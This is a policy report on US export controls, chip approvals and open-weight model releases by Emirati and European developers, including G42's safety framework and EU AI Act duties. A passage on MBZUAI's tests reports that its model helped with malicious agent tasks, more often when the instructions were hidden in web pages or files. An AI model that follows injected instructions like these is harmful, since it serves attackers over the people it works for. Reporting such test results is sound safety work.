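Suppose that in December 2026 four Emirati bodies each order 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for their own use in Abu Dhabi. The buyers are a federal ministry, TII, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a research university that also develops models. The B200's performance is well above the level at which the controls begin.

| Buyer | Does it have approval? | What the exporter needs |
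|---|---|---|
| Federal ministry | Yes, as a government agency | No licence |
| TII | Almost certainly not, as a state-owned company | A licence, unless TII gets approval first |
| MBZUAI | Unclear; the list does not name it | A licence, unless the Bureau confirms or grants approval |
| G42 | Yes, by name | No licence if the chips arrive by 6 April 2027 |

The exporter can fill the ministry's order without a licence as long as the ministry keeps the chips for itself. If the ministry bought them for TII's researchers, TII would be an end user and the exporter would need a licence.

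TII's own order is harder to classify. TII's best argument for approval is that it is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which is a government agency. But the council belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, and the rule does not define "government agencies of the UAE", so it is unclear whether the phrase includes the agencies of a single emirate. The rule's two examples, the defence ministry and the armed forces, are both federal.

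Even if the council qualifies, TII probably does not, because the exclusion of state-owned corporations closely fits its legal form. If TII argued that it was not a corporation, the Bureau could still treat it as a contractor or grantee of the council. A careful exporter would apply for a licence, or ask TII to settle the question with the Bureau first.

MBZUAI cannot rely on G42's approval because the university works closely with the group but is not part of it, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. A public university might count as a government agency, or as a grantee if the government funds it through grants, and the rule does not specify which. MBZUAI can still apply, because although the rule's introduction invites "commercial entities", the regulation opens the process to any recipient or end user in the UAE.

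G42's position is the clearest after the ministry's, but it lasts the shortest time. If its shipment were delayed until May 2027, the exporter would need a licence unless the Bureau had extended or renewed the approval.

No one has to tell the Bureau whether they plan to publish the models they train. The ministry could train a model on its chips and publish the weights without violating any condition of its approval.

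The exclusion of state-owned companies gives the United States a chance to influence TII. Approved buyers get their chips automatically, but if TII applied for a licence, American officials could ask questions and attach conditions. The Bureau made this general argument for licensing in January 2025, when it wrote that a licence requirement would let it "impose conditions that reduce the overall risk". It meant the risk of diversion and misuse, but a condition could also require a developer to test its models before release. There is no public sign that the Bureau has tried this with TII, or that TII has applied.

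### Why control over chips stops short of the weights

TII could easily avoid even a strict condition on chips, because it does not have to own the chips it uses. It trained its largest model, Falcon 180B, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. Its newer, smaller models need less computing power.

American export law has traditionally not restricted such rentals. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau's rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows this gap by requiring exporters to get a licence for chips going to a data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or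 other countries under an American arms embargo. TII is based in none of these, so it can still rent from an American cloud company or from G42, subject to their checks on customers.

The law on publication is a bigger obstacle. Under the Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR 734.7), unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public without restricting how others pass it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. Published material generally falls outside the regulations, so an American developer can put its model weights online for anyone to download, including people to whom it could not legally ship chips.

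Congress or the Bureau could change this. Section 734.7 already has an exception that keeps certain files for making guns with a 3D printer or machine tool under control even after someone posts them online. The Bureau could write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models. It would also need a basis for applying that exception to TII, because American export rules mainly cover items that are in the United States, come from there, or contain or depend on certain American technology. They would not automatically cover a model that TII trained in Abu Dhabi.

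The United States has come closest to controlling weights with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its final days. It created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, more than almost any model had used at the time. A company would have needed a licence or an exception to send such weights abroad.

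The Bureau exempted open-weight models, citing its general practice on published material and a 2024 government report that had recommended monitoring the risks of open weights but not restricting them for the time being. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a closed model above the threshold was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best open one. This is understandable, since guarding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But it meant that whoever published the strongest open model effectively set the level at which American controls began. If TII had released a model stronger than any other open one, it would have lifted controls on some American companies' closed models without breaking any American rule.

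The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including category 4E091 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The United States therefore has no dedicated export category for model weights, open or closed.

American policy has also moved towards encouraging open models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers, but says the government should create a supportive environment for open models. An executive order from the same month set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes these packages as including chips, data systems, models and applications. Washington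 wants its partners to build on American models, and making models free to download is an easy way to encourage that.

### The nuclear agreement of 2009

The UAE has previously accepted limits on its own technology in return for American technology. The UAE and the United States signed a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement in May 2009, and it came into force that December. Lawyers call it a 123 agreement, after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that requires one before any significant nuclear export.

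The UAE wanted reactors to generate electricity. The United States was worried about two related technologies. Enrichment makes uranium usable as reactor fuel but can also make it usable in a bomb, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent fuel. In Article 7 the UAE agreed to do neither on its territory, even with material and equipment that was not American. If the UAE broke this commitment, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied.

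Other measures supported the promise. The UAE had to accept a more intrusive system of international inspections before American nuclear exports could begin. It also banned enrichment and reprocessing in its own law and created a federal nuclear regulator. In return, it got access to nuclear technology and an assurance that no other country in the Middle East without nuclear weapons would receive better terms. If one did, the UAE could ask to renegotiate.

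It helped that the UAE was not giving up much. It had already announced in 2008 that it would not enrich or reprocess, since it could buy fuel more cheaply abroad, and the promise made it a more attractive partner. The embassy still cites the agreement as evidence that the United States can trust the UAE with sensitive technology.

The parallel with AI is imperfect. An enrichment plant takes years to build, and inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding it, while TII could upload a finished model in an afternoon. The United States can ask for nuclear equipment back, but nobody can return published weights. A ban on enrichment is much easier to write than a limit on AI models, most of which are harmless.

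Still, the 2009 agreement is a useful precedent for the government route. It legally bound the UAE and applied to Emirati bodies through domestic legislation. The UAE also stood to lose something it wanted if it broke the agreement.

### What a clause on model release would need

A comparable clause might bar any developer owned, controlled or mainly funded by a government in the UAE from publishing a model's weights until an agreed outside evaluator has tested the model and found it below an agreed level of danger. Each part of the clause would take some negotiation.

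The clause should apply to developers, whatever chips they use. A rule covering only models trained on chips supplied under the deal would lead to disputes over which chips TII had used, and TII could avoid the rule by renting other chips. Article 7 of the nuclear agreement avoids the same problem by covering the whole country. The clause needs the words "a government in the UAE" because TII belongs to an emirate rather than to the federal government. It should also stop a developer from passing a model to a private company to publish.

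The danger level would have to be fixed, unlike the Seoul pledge's definition of frontier AI, which moves with the leading models. The clause could refer to particular abilities, such as giving a non-expert substantial help with making a biological weapon. The evaluator would need to test the model both in its normal state and after fine-tuning it for harm.

Testing before every release would be excessive for a developer that mostly publishes small models. The clause could let TII do a brief initial assessment itself and call in the evaluator only for models near the limit. A deadline for the evaluator would reassure TII that it could not block a release by doing nothing. Thirty days, the time the Secretary of Commerce has to decide on an application under the July rule, would be a natural starting point.

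The United States can already impose penalties through the list of approved entities, because the Bureau can amend the list or let an approval expire. It could not threaten TII with removal, since TII is not on the list. To deter the Emirati government, the penalty would have to restrict chips for an entity the government cares about, such as one of its own agencies or G42. That might seem unfair to G42, which had no part in TII's decision, but the government would have made the commitment and would be responsible for the breach.

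Finally, the UAE would need to put the clause into domestic law, or at least into binding instructions to the bodies that fund developers. For TII, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council could do this quickly. A federal law would take longer but would also cover MBZUAI and any developer that another emirate set up.

### Why either government might refuse

The American government would have to ask the UAE for something that it does not ask of American companies. The nuclear agreement was reached despite a similar inequality, since the United States enriches uranium itself. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already gives different rights to countries with and without nuclear weapons, while no treaty governs who may publish an AI model. American developers would also worry that a rule for Abu Dhabi might later be applied to them.

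The clause also wouldn't make the world much safer at present. Falcon models are well behind the leading open ones, so anyone looking for a dangerous model would download something else. The US government might reasonably decide to use its influence to keep chips away from China, an effort that has already had some success, rather than risk Emirati investment over a model that few people would misuse.

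The UAE would object mainly on grounds of sovereignty. It pays for Falcon partly to avoid depending on foreign technology, and the clause would give a foreign evaluator a say in when the UAE could publish. Emirati officials might also suspect that the evaluator would pass on what it learned to American competitors. The UAE has less reason to bargain than it did in 2025, because its agencies' access to chips now has no end date and no condition about models.

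On the other hand, the clause would only require the UAE to give up something it has no immediate plan to do, as with enrichment. TII already made a similar promise in the Seoul pledge, so the government would mainly be adding its own authority. In return, it could ask for approval for TII to receive chips without a licence, for example, and for an assurance like the one in 2009 that its neighbours would not get better terms.

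The United States may therefore be the harder side to persuade. In 2009 the Atomic Energy Act required the administration to negotiate nuclear safeguards before it could approve major exports, and gave Congress a chance to review the result. No law requires an administration to ask about model testing before it approves chip exports.

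## G42 and MBZUAI, two other Emirati developers

Other Emirati developers besides TII publish open models, so it is possible to roughly compare developers under the same government. G42, the company building the data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, signed the Seoul pledge alongside TII and published a safety framework nine months later. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) did not sign the pledge. In September 2026 it released what are probably the country's most capable open models.

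### G42's owners and its open models

G42 is a holding group with businesses in cloud computing, health care and AI. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. Its shareholders include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and the American investment firm Silver Lake. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 is a borderline case of a state-funded developer because, despite its ties to the government, it has to win customers and satisfy foreign shareholders.

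G42's best-known open model is Jais, an Arabic language model released in 2023 with MBZUAI and Cerebras, an American chip company. Rose, in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation*, reported that a Hindi equivalent called Nanda followed in 2024 and that a Kazakh model was forthcoming. In January 2026 the three organisations behind Jais released K2 Think V2, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters, which MBZUAI (2026) described as open from end to end.

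Joint projects like these make it hard to tell whose promises apply. G42 has signed the Seoul pledge and MBZUAI has not, so the university could publish a model both had worked on without breaking any promise of its own.

### An agreement between two companies

Microsoft's investment came with the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between G42 and Microsoft, and neither the American nor the Emirati government is a party. Microsoft says the agreement is binding and that the companies developed it in close consultation with both governments. Both governments also oversee how the companies carry it out.

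The agreement doesn't fully fit either of the two routes. Governments shaped it, as they would a technology deal, but a company has to enforce it. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could take legal action or withdraw its services. The US government could hardly sue over a contract it had not signed, but it could refuse export licences, which G42 would probably fear more.

Microsoft and G42 do not appear to have published the text of their agreement. The fullest official account of how it works is Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). G42 was then adopting Microsoft's responsible-AI policies, partly because of commitments to the two governments. These policies cover the design and use of AI applications, and security plans for training and deploying models. They also require red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its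 weaknesses. A joint compliance committee meets every quarter, and staff from the two companies review progress every week. G42 had also stopped doing business with anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several blacklists.

The committee gives Microsoft a regular opportunity to ask about a planned release, and red teaming is useful for both open and closed models. But Microsoft said the purpose was to ensure that the companies' technologies "running on Azure", its cloud service, reach customers responsibly, and someone who downloads Jais can run it anywhere. The public account contains no rule on when G42 may publish weights and does not mention tests for severe risks. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to welcome new models from G42, since it was adding Jais to the catalogue it offers its cloud customers.

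### What the monitoring covers

G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a State Department statement that the environment was "already operational" in March 2026. G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture", a military term for a display that shows everyone the same current information.

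Neither government has published a specification for either system. From what officials have disclosed, the systems cover the chips, the people and companies using them, and the jobs the chips run. They are designed to reveal whether chips have gone missing or a banned customer has gained access.

Suppose G42 trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 1,000 of these chips. The monitors could confirm that every chip was in place, that the user was a G42 subsidiary and that the job looked like ordinary training. An engineer then uploads the finished weights to Hugging Face, about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Nothing in the public descriptions suggests that the system would block the upload or that the upload would break a rule.

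The monitoring could still help a government that wanted to control releases, because anyone who can see a large training run knows that a new model is coming before the developer can publish it. The two governments could require an outside test for any run above a certain size, but this would take a new agreement and would cover only models trained on G42's machines.

### G42's safety framework

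G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit opened. In its announcement, G42 (2025) linked the framework to the Seoul pledge and credited METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, with helping to shape it.

The framework sets one threshold for biological threats and another for cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the biological threshold, which a model crosses if it could enable someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or help to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. G42 may later add thresholds for models that act autonomously or are very good at manipulating people.

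These thresholds describe what a model can do, so they don't change when the leading models improve, unlike the Seoul pledge's definition of frontier AI.

As a model becomes more dangerous, G42 has to add safeguards. Its framework has four levels of protection against misuse and four levels of security against theft.

| Level | Protection against misuse | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant security risk; open release is possible |
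| 2 | Real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts | Access controls, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Red teaming, release in phases | Encryption, approval by several people for access |
| 4 | Maximum safeguards | Maximum security |

G42's summary of the framework mentions open release only at the first security level. This is the closest thing to a release rule in the three Emirati developers' public documents, and it follows from the other safeguards. If a model needs monitoring or access controls, publishing its weights would contradict the framework, because G42 could not apply either safeguard to a downloaded copy. However, the summary does not explicitly require models above the first level to stay closed.

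METR counts G42 among the eight developers whose frameworks include conditions for halting a model's development, and among the nine with conditions for halting deployment. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported that the protections against misuse apply to products G42 will deploy externally, which ought to include an open release.

G42 would largely be supervising itself, because the four people it named to its Frontier AI Governance Board were its own chief responsible AI officer, head of technology risk, general counsel and head of responsible AI. But it promised an annual external review and a public transparency report. It also launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, which compares AI models by their risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

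The framework was to take effect in phases, the last starting after a year. K2 Think V2 came out nine days before that year was up, so it would make a good test of the framework. A transparency report with the model's results on the biological threshold and the date of the test would be much better evidence of a change in practice than the framework itself.

### What SaferAI's score measures

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 frameworks that signatories of the Seoul pledge had published. The researchers, from SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion and combined the scores into a weighted average.

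| Part of the assessment | G42 | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 24% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

G42 came third overall, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Its rank comes mostly from its governance score, which covers areas like who makes decisions and who audits them. It scored only one percentage point above the median on identifying and analysing risks.

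Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote that SaferAI helped write the G42 document it later scored. G42 therefore had the advantage of advice from its assessor, which the other companies may not have had. The scoring criteria also come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study.

The study also assesses companies' documents, not their behaviour. Companies lost marks for phrases such as "may consider", which is one reason Google DeepMind scored below Meta. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate a company that makes detailed promises and does not keep them. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its test results, despite promising to share such results. G42's third place shows that it wrote a relatively specific framework, but not that it tests its models better than Google DeepMind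 does.

### MBZUAI and K2 Horizon

Abu Dhabi's government founded MBZUAI in 2019 as a graduate research university. The university's Institute of Foundation Models, established in May 2025, builds its large models. On 3 September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report that followed in November, describes them.

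| Model | Parameters active at a time | Size of the download | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 2.2 GB | Phones and other small devices |
| 3.7B | 3.7 billion | 10 GB | Assistants on home computers |
| 7B | 7 billion | 18 GB | Assistants on home computers |
| 32B | 32 billion | 70 GB | An organisation's own machines |
| 36B | 4 billion | 75 GB | An organisation's own machines |
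| 375B | 23 billion | 758 GB | Large servers |

The two largest models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, so they need less computation than their size suggests. The institute trained the whole family on servers containing eight Nvidia H200 chips each. The project therefore depended on American hardware wherever the servers were, and the H200 is powerful enough that most buyers in the UAE need an American export licence for it. The launch statement, MBZUAI (2026), gives no cost, but it credits the UAE's "national institutions" with building such systems, and public money presumably paid for most of the work.

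24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that the flagship model scored 47 on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 30 points above its predecessor. In the institute's own comparison with four other open models of about the same age, it came first or second on most tests of coding and of agent work, which involves carrying out tasks with software tools. On one test of tool use it scored 65.3, higher than all four and GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model. It was weaker on expert-level science.

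K2 Horizon probably does not meet the Seoul definition of frontier AI, but it comes much closer than any recent Falcon model. If the Ministerial Statement's paragraph on outside evaluations applies to any Emirati model, it most likely applies to K2 Horizon.

The institute published in stages. The launch statement presented every model as coming with its training data and code, but Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, noted the next day that the data were missing. On the flagship's Hugging Face page, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the institute offered only the final version at that stage and promised the rest later. By November it had released 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training, along with 21.6 terabytes of data. The delay probably had practical causes, but it shows that a fully open developer can publish in stages and could, if it wanted to, leave time between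 stages for outside tests.

This degree of openness lets outsiders search the training data for dangerous material and check the developer's claims, which they cannot do with weights alone. But the checkpoints include versions from before the models were trained to refuse harmful requests, so someone who wants a model without refusals can start from one of those instead of removing the refusals from a finished model.

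### What the institute tested

The institute ran two sets of safety tests. In the first, each model answered 16,458 prompts as a chatbot, and GPT-5.6 Terra judged the answers. The flagship scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing plainly harmful requests, and the smallest model scored 0.873. The flagship scored lower, 0.760, on requests for help with cyberattacks. The team also wrote tests specific to the UAE, including harmful requests about government bodies, members of the royal families and critical infrastructure. The flagship refused 99.5 per cent of these.

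The second set tested the models as agents. The flagship attempted 311 tasks in isolated environments, 254 of them malicious, and gave usable help with about 42 per cent of the malicious ones. When the malicious instructions were hidden in a web page or file, the figure rose to 62.5 per cent. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, gave usable help with 28 per cent of all the malicious tasks. *K2-Horizon* concludes that the results do not support letting any of the six models work unattended.

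Both sets of tests leave out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as deception and persuasion, which are among the severe risks the Seoul texts were about. The institute knows how K2 Horizon responds to a harmful request about an Emirati minister, but has published nothing on how much the model could help someone make a pathogen. It could have tested for this, since G42, its partner on Jais and K2 Think, had already written a biological threshold and built a set of risk tests.

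Another problem is that the technical report came out two months after the weights. According to its reference list, the team consulted the agent software's manual on 21 September, so the institute was probably still working on the agent tests, or at least writing them up, after the launch. Any results that arrived after the release could warn users but could not affect the decision to publish the weights.

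### Pledges and American law

MBZUAI is not among the 20 companies that have signed the Seoul pledge, and it does not appear to have joined a comparable one. But in February 2025 it founded the Responsible AI Foundation with G42 and Microsoft, which have both signed the pledge. Rose reported that the foundation would employ 15 research professors from the university and write guidance for energy, finance and health. That work concerns how organisations use AI and has little to do with whether a developer should publish a model.

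The institute has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. American law applies to what its staff do in California, and export rules would probably cover a model partly developed there, so the United States has more legal authority over K2 than over Falcon. For now, the exclusion for published material protects MBZUAI too. The California office would matter more if the Commerce Department removed dangerous weights from that exclusion, though the institute could then move the work to Abu Dhabi.

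California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and as Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million. But the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

A standard way to estimate the computing power used in training is to multiply the active parameters by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model learns from), and then by six. K2 Horizon's 32B model used the most, because all its parameters are active:

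6 × 32.2 billion parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens ≈ 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The 375B model used about half as much. Later fine-tuning would add a little to both figures, but California's threshold is more than 20 times higher than either. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is more than twice either figure, so the Paris office does not bring K2 Horizon under the strictest European rules. Under current law, MBZUAI's foreign offices do not give anyone the power to delay a release.

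### Why Abu Dhabi publishes its models

Emirati developers give several reasons for openness, and some leave more room for restraint than others.

National independence is one of the most common reasons given for open models. The announcement of K2 Think V2 presented the model as a milestone for the UAE's "technological sovereignty". To avoid relying on foreign suppliers, the UAE needs to have the weights and know how to produce them, but it does not need to release them publicly. An official who cared only about sovereignty could therefore accept a delayed release, as long as the decision remained the UAE's.

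G42 puts more weight on representation. Its responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, told Rose that the company wanted to speak for people outside the "polarised communities" of the United States and China, many of whose languages barely appear online. This is a good argument for publishing models in Arabic, Hindi and Kazakh, and it still holds if the models must pass a safety test before release. A few weeks' delay would do Kazakh speakers little harm, and most such models are too small to come near a sensible danger threshold.

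A developer's desire for prestige is harder to reconcile with delaying a release. MBZUAI said that K2 Horizon "cements the UAE's leadership" and called it the largest fully open release in history. A developer that wants to be first or largest risks being overtaken while it waits, and it gains no prestige from a model it holds back.

Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president and the institute's founder, also defends openness as a principle. In the launch statement he argued that the most important technology of the age should be "built with the world, not kept from it". Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) reports that he wanted the release to show policymakers and regulators that a model can be both open and competitive. The release is thus partly an argument against restrictions, and the institute would weaken its own case if it held back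 its next flagship on safety grounds. It would probably need strong evidence of danger before doing so, and its published tests are not designed to find such evidence.

None of the three organisations has ruled out restraint, and G42's framework provides for it. A foreign government would do best to ask for a test before publication rather than challenge the principle of openness. Xing argues for openness because it lets people examine the technology, and an outside evaluation is one way to examine it.

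### Why G42 published a framework and TII did not

G42 and TII have the same home government and signed the same pledge, but only G42 is known to have published a framework. There is no public sign that the government told either of them whether to publish one, and the difference suggests that it left the decision to them.

Foreign leverage is an obvious explanation. G42 needed American permission to import large numbers of chips, and Microsoft's president sat on its board. It was already adopting Microsoft's policies when it wrote the framework, and the compliance committee would have noticed a missed deadline. TII could rent the computing power it needed and had no comparable foreign shareholder.

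But American officials used this leverage to keep chips and technology away from China, and the public terms of the agreement with Microsoft do not require a framework of this kind. G42's announcement cites the Seoul pledge and lists Microsoft only as one of several business partners. The behavior of other signatories also weakens the explanation. Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada published frameworks without similar pressure. Mistral AI in France did not publish one, although Microsoft had invested in it too, on a much smaller scale.

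G42's commercial ambition explains more. It sells cloud computing and AI services across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, and it wants American technology companies as partners. After years of American suspicion about its links to China, it had more to gain than TII from a document that made it look trustworthy. Jackson told Rose that launching the Responsible AI Foundation "differentiates us from the rest of the world", and the framework, published the same week, could also set G42 apart. TII's parent also tries to earn money from its research, but TII doesn't have to win people's trust before they can use Falcon.

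G42 also had help from METR and SaferAI, which knew what other companies' frameworks contained, and it had a chief responsible AI officer whose job was to get such a document finished. Outside help helps explain how a company with little experience of severe-risk testing produced a fairly specific framework on time, though not why G42 wanted one. Of the three conditions, this is the easiest for an outsider to reproduce.

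Two developers are too few to separate these causes, which probably reinforced one another. American pressure gave G42 a reason to care about its reputation, and the pledge set out what it had to publish and by when. MBZUAI had some of the same foreign ties, including American chips, an American office and a partnership with G42. It had made no pledge, so it had no deadline to meet, and it has not published a framework.

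METR or SaferAI could offer TII and MBZUAI the same help, which would take little effort. If TII accepted, that would suggest it lacks a framework because the work was a low priority and it had too few staff. If TII refused, an outsider would have good reason to take the matter to the Executive Council, which, unlike a drafting partner, can give TII instructions.

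## OpenEuroLLM and Apertus under European law

MBZUAI has made no pledge about testing its models, so it cannot be held to one. Developers who publish models in Europe can have legal duties even if they have pledged nothing. The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, which can include public universities, developers in other countries and organisations that give their models away.

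OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that builds models with EU money, and Apertus, a Swiss university project, both present themselves as complying with the EU AI Act. The Act requires them to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but it does not require them to test models like their current ones for severe risks.

### OpenEuroLLM's first model

OpenEuroLLM has 20 partners. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project and AMD Silo AI co-leads it, according to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026). AMD Silo AI is a Finnish laboratory owned by the American chip company AMD. The project's budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the EU's Digital Europe programme. Charles University (2025) lists industry and national funders, including the Czech education ministry, as the other contributors.

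The consortium trains its models on public supercomputers and has secured time on four large machines belonging to EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. But Hajič said in March 2026 that the consortium still needed more time for its final models.

On 3 December 2026 the consortium released its first official model, which has 9 billion parameters. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the launch announcement, reports that the consortium trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 chips of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. The consortium published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with intermediate checkpoints, code, training logs and most of the training data.

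Prelude is a base model, so it continues a text and does not follow instructions. The consortium states that it has "not been instruction-tuned, aligned, or safety-filtered" and that nobody should use it as a chatbot without further work. Someone who wants a model that never refuses therefore has no safety training to remove. The added danger is probably small, because better models of the same size are already available. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026), a German trade report, found that Prelude did better on average on German tests than the other fully open models in the comparison, but clearly worse than Qwen3.5 9B, a Chinese open-weight model.

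The evaluations in the announcement cover knowledge and language skills, with extra detail for German, Norwegian and Finnish, but do not include a test for severe risks. The OpenEuroLLM consortium plans to evaluate models on "regulatory aspects", but *OELLM's Deliverables* lists the report on that work as due on 31 January 2028, the same day as the final models. A second report, on training and regulatory compliance, has the same deadline. Neither will be ready in time to affect the release of the 32-billion-parameter model that the consortium is already training, unless the team finishes the relevant tests long before the deadline.

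A conversational version of Prelude should follow within weeks. It will be a better guide to the consortium's safety practice, because developers normally train a model to refuse harmful requests at that stage.

### Apertus and its users

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) published the first Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Apertus is part of the Swiss AI Initiative, which receives federal money through the ETH Board, the body that oversees ETH Zurich and EPFL. The Apertus team trains its models on Alps, a supercomputer at CSCS, which is a unit of ETH Zurich. Unlike OpenEuroLLM, the team does not have to ask another country's computing centre for time.

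Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. CSCS (2026) reported that the model can process images and audio as well as text, and is better at reasoning and using software tools. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes a public chat service based on the larger model.

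The team's published safety work deals mainly with data and harmful answers. For the first release, the team filtered out personal data and toxic text. It also left out pages from websites that had asked AI developers not to collect them, including copies others had collected before the request. It changed the training method to make the model less likely to repeat long passages word for word, and tested the finished model for bias, toxic language and responses to harmful requests. It does not appear to have tested how much a retrained Apertus could help someone make a weapon, or to have set a level of danger at which it would withhold a model. The announcement of version 1.5 does not mention safety tests.

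Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". That is a fair reason to expect little severe risk from it today. But the team plans regular releases with steadily expanding abilities, so it will need a way to notice when that reason no longer holds.

### When a free release counts as placing a model on the market

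The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model. Under Article 3, this can be a company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market under its own name, even for free. Under Article 2, the provider can be based outside the EU, so a download page run from Zurich or Abu Dhabi can bring a developer within the law.

A provider makes a model available on the market only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity". ETH Zurich, a public university, could argue that it falls outside this definition because giving away research results is not commercial, whatever other people later do with them.

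The argument has some force, but the phrase has a broad meaning in the EU's general guidance on product law. Under that guidance, a nonprofit can carry on a commercial activity if it supplies products in a business-related setting, and regular supply suggests that it does. Apertus has a schedule of updates and a licence that permits commercial use, and its makers advertise it to companies. OpenEuroLLM has commercial partners and exists partly to help European businesses build products. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also list uploading a model to a public repository for direct download as an example of placing it on the market. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which make the final decision.

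Two research exemptions offer these projects only limited help. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Apertus team promotes a canton's translation service and a newsroom's search tool, neither of which is scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it covers training but stops applying once the model is uploaded. OpenEuroLLM calls Prelude a "research foundation", which helps its case a little, but the licence allows any company to build a product on the model.

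A further problem for a consortium is identifying the provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it will usually be the coordinator. If so, Charles University, the Czech coordinator, is responsible for Prelude under the Act, even though AMD Silo AI co-led the work and an Italian centre ran the computer. Having one responsible body simplifies enforcement, but the university could have to answer for its partners' decisions, so it has good reason to insist on knowing what they put into a model.

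### The duties that remain for open models

The Act exempts open models from several duties if their licence lets people freely use, change and redistribute them, and if the developer publishes the weights and information on the architecture and use. Apache 2.0 meets the licensing condition. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

| Duty | Prelude and Apertus | An open model with systemic risk |
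|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give technical information to companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | Yes |
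| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against theft and tampering | No | Yes |

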